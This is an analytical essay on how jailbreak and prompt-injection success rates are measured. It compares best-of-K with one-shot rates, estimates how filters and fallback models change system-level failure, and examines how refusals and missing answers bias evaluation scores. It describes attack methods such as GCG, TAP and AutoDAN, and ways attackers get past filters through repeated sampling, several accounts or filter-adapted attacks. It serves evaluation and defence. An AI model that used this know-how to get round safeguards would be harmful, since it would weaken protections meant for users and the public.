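Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixes the two rates. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, while an established method, GCG, had a rate of 0.31. They concluded that their method was more effective.

For GCG, they had refined each prompt over 500 steps and then generated one output. For Generation Exploitation, they had generated 392 outputs per prompt, eight under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its next word. A scoring model picked the output it rated most harmful, and the judge evaluated only that one. The 0.31 is therefore a one-attempt rate and the 0.89 is in effect a best-of-392 rate, so the two are not directly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would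 also have given GCG 392 attempts, using 392 of the 500 versions of each prompt that it produced during refinement.

They then repeated the experiment to find out how much of the 0.89 came from the decoding settings and how much from the number of tries. They used the same 100 prompts and 49 settings, plus two higher temperatures, and drew 49 outputs per prompt under every setting. Temperature is the main control on randomness. For the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random.

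The outputs for individual prompts explain the difference. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance to a small one. The average hardly changed, but more prompts could succeed at least once in 49 tries, much like the change between the first invented set and the second. For the smaller 7B model, however, the one-shot rate rose noticeably with temperature.

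A one-shot rate of 0.2 is below GCG's 0.31. The two figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the published ranking might have been reversed if each attack had been limited to one output. Both Llama models date from 2023, so these numbers illustrate a measurement error but don't show how safe current models are.

### Asking again as a baseline

If repetition alone can raise a success rate this much, an attack scored on its best attempt needs to be compared with plain repetition. Junjie Chu and colleagues, who wrote the 160 supposedly harmful prompts discussed earlier, scored 17 jailbreak methods on the best of about 50 attempts each but allowed their no-jailbreak baseline only one attempt.

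Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the original study, resampling the unaltered prompts at a temperature of 2.0 reached a success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had reached 0.88, but most of the others were below 0.6, which is worse than resampling.

The comparison is not exact, because the two studies used different judges. The 0.83 also overstates harm, because some of the 160 prompts are harmless and best-of-K accumulates the judge's mistakes along with the real successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* suggests how much such mistakes can matter. Repeating unchanged requests produced a success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Even 42% is high for an attack that only repeats the request,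 and a new jailbreak should have to beat repetition under the same judge and with the same number of attempts.

### Choosing the best version of an attack

Researchers can also select among versions of an attack by trying many and reporting the one with the highest success rate over the whole test. Some papers call this "Top-1", but others use that name for best-of-K.

The top template's score is partly luck. Suppose 50 templates each have a 20% chance of success on any prompt, and researchers try all of them on 100 prompts. The templates are equally good, but the top one will score about 29% on average. If the researchers then try it on fresh prompts, its expected score drops back to 20%. This is the same regression to the mean that affects prompts chosen because an earlier model failed on them. Researchers making a claim about the template can therefore correct for the luck by testing it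 on fresh prompts.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes publishing two figures beside the best score. The first is the gap between the success rates of the best and average versions of the attack, divided by the best rate. If the best version succeeds 60% of the time and the average one 15%, this figure is 0.75, and the best score describes an extreme case. The second is the share of prompts that at least one version broke. This is a best-of-K rate that counts different versions instead of repeated attempts, and in the same example it can be well above 60% if the versions succeed on different prompts.

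### Results that change on a rerun

Success rates with a fixed number of attempts can also be hard to reproduce. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same automated attack three times on a model without added defenses, changing only the random seed. The correlation between the sets of goals broken in different runs averaged 0.62, where 1 means two runs broke exactly the same goals and 0 means they agreed no more than chance would predict. When identical responses were graded twice, the two gradings agreed at 0.93, so most of the variation came from the attack's random search.

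At 0.62, two runs that each broke 50 of 100 goals would have about 40 in common. A tester would report 50% from either run alone, but about 60% after counting every goal broken in at least one of them.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, examined the model's part in this variation without using jailbreaks. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and seed, and labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. These percentages also depend on the number of attempts, since more runs could raise them but not lower them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the label based on all the samples 92.5% of the time.

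Such flips have a limited effect on a one-shot rate, because over hundreds of prompts, flips toward refusal partly offset flips toward harmful replies. They don't offset each other under best-of-K, where one harmful reply decides the result for a prompt, however many of the other replies are refusals.

Stability also varied by topic. Fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label for 89% of the 112 copyright requests, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. If this pattern holds elsewhere, extra attempts will raise the score most on requests whose harmfulness is most debatable.

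Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) did the opposite of best-of-K and counted a jailbreak as successful only if a judge model rated it harmful ten times in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, but did not change the ranking of the attacks. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was zero, so it is evidence about the judge more than the attacks. The test also had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved a rate by ten points.

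### Attackers who retry

The case for best-of-K is that real attackers can retry. Someone looking for help with a weapon can ask again after a refusal, or use a simple script to send thousands of requests in parallel. Feng and colleagues argue that one-shot tests therefore underestimate the risk, and that the rate after many attempts is closer to what an attacker would achieve. This is surely right for a determined attacker, since a 1% one-shot rate offers little protection against a person who can ask 392 times.

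The argument requires that the attacker can recognize the successful reply. In the 392-output study, a scoring model trained the same way as the judge chose the reply, and the success rate was only modestly lower than when the judge chose. A novice with 392 plausible recipes and no way to check them is less able to pick out one that works.

Counting the best of many attempts also assumes that one successful reply is enough for an attacker. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single biological answer getting past one layer of defense, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps. If a project requires ten successful answers and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker will need 1,000 attempts on average. Most people who receive a harmful reply are not attackers. For a distressed user who asks a question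 once, the relevant risk is the chance that a single reply is harmful.

### Success by number of attempts

A test can serve both purposes by reporting success as a function of the number of attempts allowed. OpenAI does this in the card's multi-turn jailbreak test, where each attempt is a whole conversation. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the score is one minus the best-of-n rate. The score at n = 1 is the one-shot result, and scores at larger n show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. The curve of scores across n is a model-level result, like the card's results on fixed jailbreak prompts.

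A single point on such a curve is consistent with very different rates at other numbers of attempts. For example, Gray Swan estimated a rate of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol over 15 attempts. If every attempt on every scenario had the same chance, the rate would be 2.1% after one attempt and 88% after 100. If instead 27% of scenarios always failed and the rest never did, the rate would be 27% after any number of attempts. The card's chart also shows the rates for one and ten attempts, which narrows the possibilities considerably.

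Evaluators can estimate the early part of the curve without running a new experiment for each budget. If a goal has c successes in n recorded attempts, its best-of-K rate for any K up to n is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success.

For budgets larger than n, putting the observed rate c/n into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K can underestimate the chance of success on goals that never succeeded in the sample. It gives them a zero chance at any budget, although some would have succeeded on a later attempt, such as the 300th. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the rate at 1,000, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. This method's predictions were too low by 12 percentage points on average, and never too high.

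In their alternative, the chances of success across goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α comes from the fit. If 30% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 12% will be unbroken after 1,000. The average error was 1.7 points. The fit holds only for the attack, model, judge and prompts that produced it. The Beta distribution also doesn't allow for a group of goals that can never be broken, so it predicts that every goal will eventually be broken, which may be too pessimistic for a model that reliably refuses some requests.

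### When retrying costs an account

For a model like Llama 2, which anyone can download and run, only computing power limits K. The provider of a deployed system can also restrict attempts. A rate limit slows an attacker by capping the number of attempts per hour, and a ban ends all attempts from that account.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure a 5% chance of triggering a ban. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then

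0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%,

compared with 98% for 392 unhindered attempts. The model is no better at refusing than before. But an attacker with ten accounts is back up to 84%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get a new account. On average this attacker would use up about six. If replacing each one took two days, the expected delay would be about ten days.

Repeated attempts can change p as well as K. OpenAI says it may respond to suspicious accounts with extra monitoring, stricter blocking, restricted access, suspension or a ban. It also applies a more conservative refusal boundary to accounts it considers high-risk. The 200th request from such an account is therefore less likely to succeed than the first, and the formula for independent attempts overstates the attacker's chances. An attacker who spreads the requests over many accounts may avoid some of these measures,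 and OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes users who work across several accounts.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could account for bans in a test. Actually banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. So in the main test, the system only tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. A separate team estimates this penalty by trying to get new accounts past the provider's identity checks. The test produces a curve for each tester that relates the number of harmful requests fulfilled to the time spent evading safeguards.

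Time is a better scale than the number of attempts, K, for a deployed system, because some attempts risk the loss of an account, which takes time to replace, and others don't. This time penalty is hard to measure because some ways of obtaining accounts are illegal, so testers cannot try them. The developer may have to rely on expert judgment of how long they would take.

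## Filters that act before and after the model

Most published jailbreak results come from testing the model alone. To judge a deployed product from them, a reader has to work out how many of the successful attacks would still have succeeded with the filters running.

Xin and colleagues collected the data to answer this for a range of older models, in a study published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They merged five existing benchmarks, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful prompts in ten categories. They paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same topic, such as a request for a poem glorifying the Holocaust with a request for a poem about the Holocaust.

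The targets were five small open models (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen2.5) and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The study used ten attack methods, though not every attack on every model. In TAP, the method that matters most below, one language model keeps rewriting the request and another discards the weaker drafts. The six filters were OpenAI's moderation service, three specialized classifiers (LlamaGuard, PromptGuard and InjecGuard), GradSafe and o3. GradSafe examines a model's internal gradients and checks only the prompt. The researchers used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by asking it whether a text was harmful. GPT-4 was the judge.

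For each combination they calculated four rates. If G is a goal, P the attack prompt written for it and N the 417 goals, the rates are

success without filters: a = (goals with Judge(G, LLM(P)) = 1) / N

input detection rate = (goals where the filter flags P) / N

output detection rate = (goals where the filter flags LLM(P)) / N

pass rate: b = (goals where the filter flags neither P nor LLM(P)) / N.

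The definitions require the model's output for every prompt, including those the input filter flagged, so these data are not missing any outputs, unlike the invented log, in which 400 requests went unanswered.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested, and that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

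### Why the pass rate is not a failure rate

A refusal that gets through both checks counts as a pass, as in the invented log. When the researchers used an attack called DeepInception on Qwen2.5, 27% of the goals passed OpenAI's filter, but the success rate was 0% because the judge found no harmful output.

This makes the colors in the paper's main tables hard to interpret. The tables show pass rates in green when they are below the success rate without filters and in red when they are above it. For the AutoDAN attack on Llama 2, the success rate is 0.17 and the pass rate is 0.57, so the cell is red. But a filter that only blocks can't create successes, so the deployed system would have produced harmful output for at most 17% of goals. At least 40% of the goals passed both checks without harmful output.

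The deployed system fails when an attack gets past the filters and succeeds against the model, so its failure rate is the model's attack success rate times the filters' pass rate among successful attacks. The tables give the pass rate among all attacks, which can be very different, so multiplying the two reported rates can give the wrong result.

### Limits on the joint rate

The two published rates do set limits on the joint rate, the share of goals for which the attack both succeeds and passes. It cannot exceed either a or b, since every joint case belongs to both groups. For the lower limit, note that the share of goals in at least one of the groups is a + b minus the joint rate, and that this share cannot exceed 1. The joint rate is therefore at least a + b − 1, and it cannot be negative. Together,

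max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(a, b).

Here are the limits for two of the study's results, both for TAP with OpenAI's filter.

| Model | Success (a) | Pass (b) | Limits on the joint rate | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0 to 0.31 | 0.12 |

The attack succeeds against Mistral nearly every time, so almost every attempt that passes the filter succeeds, and the upper and lower limits are nearly equal. For Llama 2, the same filter might stop every successful attack or none of them. Multiplying gives 0.12, but this is only one possible value, and it is correct only if passing the filter and succeeding are independent.

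The gap between the limits is the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. A model-level score is therefore most informative about the deployed system when the model almost always or almost never fails, and least informative when both rates are near one half.

Xin and colleagues also computed one joint rate directly, for TAP on Mistral with OpenAI's filter. It was 28.4%, compared with 97.6% without the filter, which agrees with the limits, allowing for rounding. Attacks not adapted to a filter understate what an adaptive attacker can achieve. In the same experiment, a version of TAP adapted to the filter succeeded 88.3% of the time. There is no direct figure for Llama 2, where one would have been more informative.

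Much of the paper's conclusion still holds because the joint rate cannot exceed the pass rate. A filter with a low pass rate therefore protects the system however weak the model is. The highest pass rate for o3 in any combination was 9%, so these attacks would have obtained harmful output from a system guarded by o3 for at most 9% of goals, and usually far fewer.

However, the claim that at least one of the six filters catches nearly every attack is weaker than it sounds, because one of them, PromptGuard, flagged every harmless prompt in the test at the setting used in the study. A filter that flags everything will catch any attack, so the useful evidence comes from o3 and, for many attacks, LlamaGuard.

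A few of the published figures must also be wrong. A pass rate can't be higher than the share of prompts that the input filter did not flag. For the PAIR attack on GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's filter flagged 57% of prompts, so at most 43% could pass, but the table lists a pass rate of 50%. The two TAP results above are within this limit.

### When the model and the filter fail together

There are good reasons to expect the filter's failures to be correlated with the model's, in which case multiplying their failure rates gives the wrong joint rate. Suppose half of all harmful prompts are plainly worded and half are disguised, and that the model and the filter each fail on 40% of the disguised prompts and none of the plain ones. Each then fails on 20% of prompts overall, and multiplying gives a joint rate of 4%. The true rate is 8%, even if the two fail independently within the disguised half, because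 the same prompts are difficult for both. In general, the joint rate is the product of the two failure rates plus the covariance between the failures.

Llama Guard was built on Llama 2, and a filter trained from the same base model as the model it protects may fail on some of the same inputs.

The covariance can also be negative. A disguise that hides a request from the filter may also hide it from the model, so the attacker gets a useless answer. One example in the study is ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a request and places it inside a fictional or technical scenario. On Mistral, LlamaGuard flagged 85% of these prompts. Of the flagged prompts, 87% would have succeeded, compared with about 67% of those it missed. So 10% of the attacks got past the input check and succeeded, compared with about 13% if evading the filter and succeeding against the model had been independent.

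An output filter separately lowers the covariance, because it lets refusals through and blocks some harmful answers. The sign of the covariance is therefore hard to predict for any given system.

The two stages of a filter can also flag the same attacks. With TAP on Mistral, OpenAI's filter flagged 71% of the prompts and 34% of the outputs. If its misses at the two stages were independent, 19% (0.29 × 0.66) would have passed both, but 28% did. Adding the output check to the input check reduced the share that got through by only about one percentage point, because nearly all the outputs it flagged came from prompts that the input check would already have blocked.

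Xin and colleagues suggest that a filter's performance also depends on how well the model resists attacks. The two Llama models resisted most attacks, and the researchers think the attacks that succeeded were stealthier, which led to higher pass rates. The pass rates are poor evidence for this, since a model that refuses more will have a higher pass rate anyway, but the output detection rates support it. Under TAP, OpenAI's filter flagged only 4% of Llama 2's outputs, while the judge, GPT-4, found 31% harmful. Even if every flagged output was harmful, the filter missed at least 87% of the harmful ones. For Mistral, the same calculation gives between 65% and 67%. Unless GPT-4 was too ready to call Llama 2's answers harmful, the filter did worse on the outputs of the more resistant model. A detection rate measured on an easily broken model would then overstate how well the filter works on a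 more resistant one.

Some Anthropic results on prompt injection, the kind of hidden-instruction attack that Gray Swan tested, suggest the same pattern. Anthropic's older safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 10.7%, a reduction of about 22%. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the more resistant model, they lowered it from 8.0% to 7.6%, a reduction of only 5%. Each success rate is based on between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts, so the difference between the two reductions could still be due to chance. Improved safeguards removed more than 80% of the successes against both models, so filters do not always show this pattern.

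A larger difference appears in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on simulated workplace tasks, such as handling email and sales. The safeguard, which users get by default, is a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user for approval. The table shows how often each model's actions led to an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
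|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 19.7% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy removed 57% of Sol's bad outcomes but only 12% of Astra's, perhaps because OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful about consequential actions and the instructions mostly told it to do what it already did. Sol's rate of bad outcomes is about 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times Astra's with it, as in the default setup. Luna and Sol also swap ranks, although the gaps between them are small enough to be chance. Comparing the models without the policy correctly shows that Astra has a lower rate than Sol, but the ratio is about twice what users would encounter.

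### The cost to harmless requests

A filter can do well on a test made up only of harmful requests by blocking everything, so Xin and colleagues needed the paired harmless requests. The first two columns of figures below come from prompts without a jailbreak. The last column shows the limits derived above, applied to TAP on Mistral.

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Limits on the joint rate |
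|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 26% to 28% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 6% to 8% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% to 2% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 53% to 55% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 9% to 11% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 0% to 1% |

LlamaGuard flags nearly the same share of harmless prompts as OpenAI's service but has a much lower joint rate. Replacing LlamaGuard with o3 removes most of the remaining successes, but it more than doubles the share of harmless prompts flagged and adds about seven seconds and one cent per conversation. The figures for harmless prompts may be unreliable, because a chart in the same paper implies 2% for GradSafe instead of 12%.

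These harmless prompts are deliberately close to harmful ones, so a filter should flag far fewer of the recipe requests and homework questions that make up ordinary use. But when harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter blocks 77% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It would block 770 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so 87% of its blocks would be mistakes.

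Because Claude Fable 5.1 has stronger cybersecurity skills than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the model's classifiers and says they will continue to block some harmless and borderline uses. They make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) points to a gap of 5.1 percentage points between them on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that intervened on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks, which an ordinary user would experience as a weaker model.

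### When a filter hands over to another model

The limits on the joint rate assume that a flagged request yields nothing. Some systems instead pass it to a fallback model. According to paddo, a classifier on the earlier Fable 5 sent the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 card's own tests ran on the fallback model.

The system-level rate then has a second part:

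system-level rate = P(attack passes and beats the main model) + P(filter flags attack and it beats the fallback model).

If the filter flags 90% of attacks, the main model fails on 10% of the rest, and the fallback model fails on 5% of the flagged attacks it receives, the system's failure rate is 1% + 4.5%, or 5.5%. The fallback produces more than four-fifths of these failures, and a test of the main model alone would miss them. Neither the filter's 10% pass rate nor the 1% rate at which attacks pass the filter and succeed against the main model equals the system's failure rate. If the fallback is much easier to attack, the system's failure rate could even exceed the main model's own. A harmful answer from a less capable model may do less damage, but it counts the same in a simple success rate.

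Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier on Fable 5 blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That technique had led the US government to impose export controls on the model. By the upper limit, attackers using it in the same form could obtain harmful output from Fable 5 itself in fewer than 1% of attempts, however the model would have responded without the classifier. This is a strong result for that technique, but it doesn't limit how often other techniques succeed or what a fallback model might answer.

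### Which safeguards were running

These calculations require knowing which safeguards were on during a test. The safeguard settings change several times in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, and not only for the tests on users under 18. The table lists those settings, along with two examples from Anthropic.

| System card | Test | Safeguards outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Difficult conversations and jailbreaks | Off |
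| GPT-6 Astra | Users under 18 | On |
| GPT-6 Astra | Subtle signs of self-harm or violence | Results with and without one safeguard |
| GPT-6 Astra | Obeying restrictions, including the honeypot | Off |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's prompt injections | On for Astra, not stated for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | Workplace tasks | Results with and without the confirmation policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Misuse of coding and computer-use agents | Off |
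| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt injection of browser agents | Results with and without safeguards |

Astra did much better than Sol in the Gray Swan test. OpenAI describes the tested version of Astra as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" but does not describe Sol that way. The comparison is fair if both had safeguards, but if Sol had none, it compares a model with a system, and some of the improvement is due to the filters. OpenAI could settle this by adding a sentence to the card saying whether Sol had safeguards.

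OpenAI states more explicitly that its tests of whether models deceive users left out the standard instructions that its products include to discourage deception. These instructions change what users receive, although they are neither part of the trained model nor a filter.

Anthropic reports a similar effect in its model card for Claude Opus 5. The model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it receives safety instructions, than through the API without those instructions. Opus 5 therefore has at least two system-level scores, one for claude.ai users and another for developers who use the API without added instructions.

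The same card states that all evaluations "include safeguards" unless it specifies otherwise. This statement comes right after a description of a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, so the word could refer to safety training, outside filters or both. Readers would treat the default result as a system-level score if they took the word to mean filters, but as a model-level score if they took it to mean training.

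Anthropic reports in its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it tested misuse of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. In this setting, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. This is a weakness of the model, but the refusal rate does not measure how much it affects users, which depends on whether the production safeguards stop the requests that Opus 5.5 accepts and the other models refused.

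The clearest practice is to publish success rates with and without safeguards for the same attacks, as Anthropic did in May 2026 for Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports that, with extended reasoning on, prompt injections against the model as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With extended reasoning off and safeguards on, no attacks succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

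The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* later reported an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5, also across 129 scenarios. How much this improves on Opus 4.8 depends on whether the safeguards were on. If they were, there was little left to improve, because Opus 4.8 had already reached zero in one of its two settings. If they were off, the model's own failure rate fell from nearly a third of attempts to zero, which would be a major advance in training.

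The number of attempts also matters, because a filter that works very well on single attempts can look almost useless when success is measured over 200. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, the attack success rate against an agent operating a graphical interface was 78.6% after 200 attempts without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. The safeguards lowered that rate by only about a quarter, but they may have stopped a much larger share of individual attempts. For example, a filter that stops nine out of ten otherwise successful attempts would lower a 20% chance of success per attempt to 2%. After 200 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success would still be 98%, compared with practically 100% without the filter.

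## Refusals, blocked requests and errors left out of the score

Filters also interrupt tests that don't involve attacks. An evaluator who sends 600 harmless questions to a commercial model may get back 550 answers, 30 refusals or blocks and 20 error messages. The evaluator then has to count the missing answers as failures, count them as safe outcomes or leave them out. If enough answers are missing, this choice can move a model from the bottom of a ranking to near the top.

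### Three ways for answers to be missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the gaps depend on, using a scheme that dates to Donald Rubin's 1976 work. As in the covariance identity, Y is a case's outcome, and S = 1 if the evaluator has that outcome. X is whatever the evaluator knows about every case, such as its topic.

- Missing completely at random: P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1). The gaps have nothing to do with the cases.
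- Missing at random: P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X). The gaps depend on known characteristics, but among cases that share those characteristics they are unrelated to the outcome.
- Missing not at random: P(S = 1 | X, Y) depends on Y even among cases with the same X.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) used 12 models as judges to test whether a run of earlier verdicts in a conversation influences the next one. A full disk interrupted the work on one model, Qwen3 30B, and left 272 of its 8,190 planned calls without a result. The interruption was unrelated to the answers the model would have given, so these results are probably missing completely at random, and dropping them only loses some precision. A crash can still introduce bias if the script runs one kind of question last.

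An input filter can leave answers missing at random, because it acts before the model has replied. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) had models play a guessing game over sets of up to 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs. The Chinese provider Moonshot rejected three of the paragraphs, which were about Taiwan's navy, a purged Chinese intellectual and a detained Hong Kong activist. Z.ai, another Chinese provider, rejected only the one about the activist. Each prompt contained the whole set, so a single paragraph could get the entire request rejected, and Potash had to find the rejected paragraphs by repeatedly halving the set and resubmitting it. The rejections depended on the text, which Potash has, not on how well the model would have played. An evaluator who knows what triggers a filter can use answered requests of the same kind in place of the blocked ones,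 unless the filter blocks every request of that kind.

Replies that an output filter blocks because they are harmful are missing not at random. The same can be true of replies that a script cannot read. Temkit's script could not extract a yes or no from 7.09% of replies, mostly from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which tended to give malformed or long conditional answers. A model that hedges is probably undecided, and Temkit found that earlier verdicts had about twice as much influence when the model was undecided. Leaving out the hedged replies may therefore remove the cases that matter most to the study.

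Temkit tested how much the unreadable replies could matter by filling in their missing verdicts in the two most extreme ways. The average effect was 0.17 standard deviations without those replies, 0.025 with one set of invented verdicts and 0.32 with the other. The missing 7% of replies could therefore make the effect nearly vanish or nearly double, although neither extreme is likely.

Evaluators cannot tell from the recorded answers whether an answer's outcome affected its chance of being missing, because they would need to know the missing outcomes. The labels in an error log don't settle this either. Potash found that Gemini 3.8 Flash, on its highest reasoning setting, could use 30,000 to 61,000 tokens thinking about a single call and reach its output limit before finishing its answer. A script might log this as a technical error, but models often think longest about hard questions, and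 if the errors fall on those questions, dropping them makes the test easier. Potash ran the model on its medium setting instead.

### Comparing systems only on what they answered

Evaluators often deal with refusals by scoring each system on the requests it answered. Both systems may have received the same requests, but the scores then cover different ones. A small causal diagram shows the problem, with each arrow meaning "affects":

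System → Answered ← Danger of the request → Harmful answer

Whether a request gets an answer depends on the system, since some refuse more than others, and on how dangerous the request is. In a causal diagram, "Answered" therefore has two arrows pointing into it, which makes it a collider. Testers send every system the same prompts, so the system and the danger of the request are unrelated in the full test. They are related among answered requests, because a request that a cautious system answered was probably mild. That system's answers will then look less harmful even if it handles any given request no better than its rival. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. It distorts the effect that the testers want to measure, which would be a direct arrow from "System" to "Harmful answer".

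Suppose testers send three systems the same 500 high-risk and 500 low-risk requests.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk requests answered | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Low-risk requests answered | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful share of high-risk answers | 40% | 40% | 72% |
| Harmful share of low-risk answers | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| Harmful share of all answers | 22% | 10% | 22% |
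| Harmful answers per request sent | 22% | 6% | 13% |

For each kind of request, A's and B's answers are equally harmful, but B's overall share of harmful answers is less than half of A's. Scoring only the answers therefore makes B's answers look better than A's. It also hides a difference between A and C, which have identical overall shares even though C's answers are worse for both kinds of request.

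B and C deliver fewer harmful answers per request than A because they refuse most of the dangerous requests. This improves safety, but it is not evidence that the answers they do give are better. To judge the answers, testers would have to compare the systems separately on high-risk and low-risk requests, which is possible only if they have labeled the requests by whatever made the systems refuse. Without such labels, the refused answers are missing not at random.

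### Refusals removed from a bias audit

Researchers who audit models for bias often start by discarding refusals, because a short refusal gives them little to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (November 2026), Kashif, Sadek and colleagues examined what this step removes. They asked three small open models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, about people described as American or North Korean who had a mental health condition or had recovered from one. They collected 360 responses to questions about how the model would feel about, for example, renting the person a room, and another 360 to questions about what action to take in situations such as assigning tasks at work.

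All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama. In the set about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. In the set about actions, it refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 1.76. An audit that drops refusals would not record this difference.

Dropping the refusals also changes each model's share of the responses being compared. In the set about feelings, Llama wrote 40 of the 160 remaining responses about Americans (25%) but 17 of the 137 about North Koreans (12%). Part of any difference between the nationalities could therefore come from differences between Llama and the other two models.

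Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back. They scored everything with seven instruments: two word lists, a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. The table shows the North Korean score divided by the American score in the set about feelings, for the four instruments on which refusals made a clear difference.

| Instrument | Refusals left out | Refusals included |
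|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 |

On three of the seven instruments, bias against the group that Llama refused more often now appeared smaller. The explanation is mostly arithmetic. Each nationality had 180 responses, and 160 of the American ones and 137 of the North Korean ones were not refusals. If every refusal counts as unbiased, the American rate is multiplied by 160/180 and the North Korean rate by 137/180, so the ratio of the North Korean rate to the American rate is multiplied by 137/160, or about 0.86. This would lower the Llama judge's ratio from 2.38 to 2.04, almost exactly the published 2.03.

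A model that will barely discuss North Koreans also writes fewer biased sentences about them, so the lower ratio is correct as a measure of biased text per request but a poor measure of how fairly the model treats them.

HurtLex's ratio rose only because every refusal was scored as hurtful by mistake. The software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and the list of hurtful words includes "can". With "can" removed from the list, the ratio with refusals included was 0.77. The classifier flagged none of the refusals, and the two Gemma judges flagged most responses of every kind.

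The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in 10 of those it identified the refusal as the harm. But it evaluates one response at a time, so it cannot detect which group the model refuses more often. Kashif and colleagues conclude that a more accurate judge would not solve this problem, because the disparity appears only when groups are compared.

The original refusal filter searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, but 20 of Llama's refusals in the set about actions used a curved one. All 20 were replies to North Korean prompts. Without a correction, the filter would have found 38 North Korean refusals instead of 58, and the ratio would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. The 20 missed refusals would have been scored as answers.

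Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in completed answers. They also suggest a third category for responses that give an answer after an opening disclaimer, such as a reminder that the speaker is an AI. Counting these as refusals would have obscured the result, because they were more common in responses about Americans (28 of 160, compared with 8 of 137).

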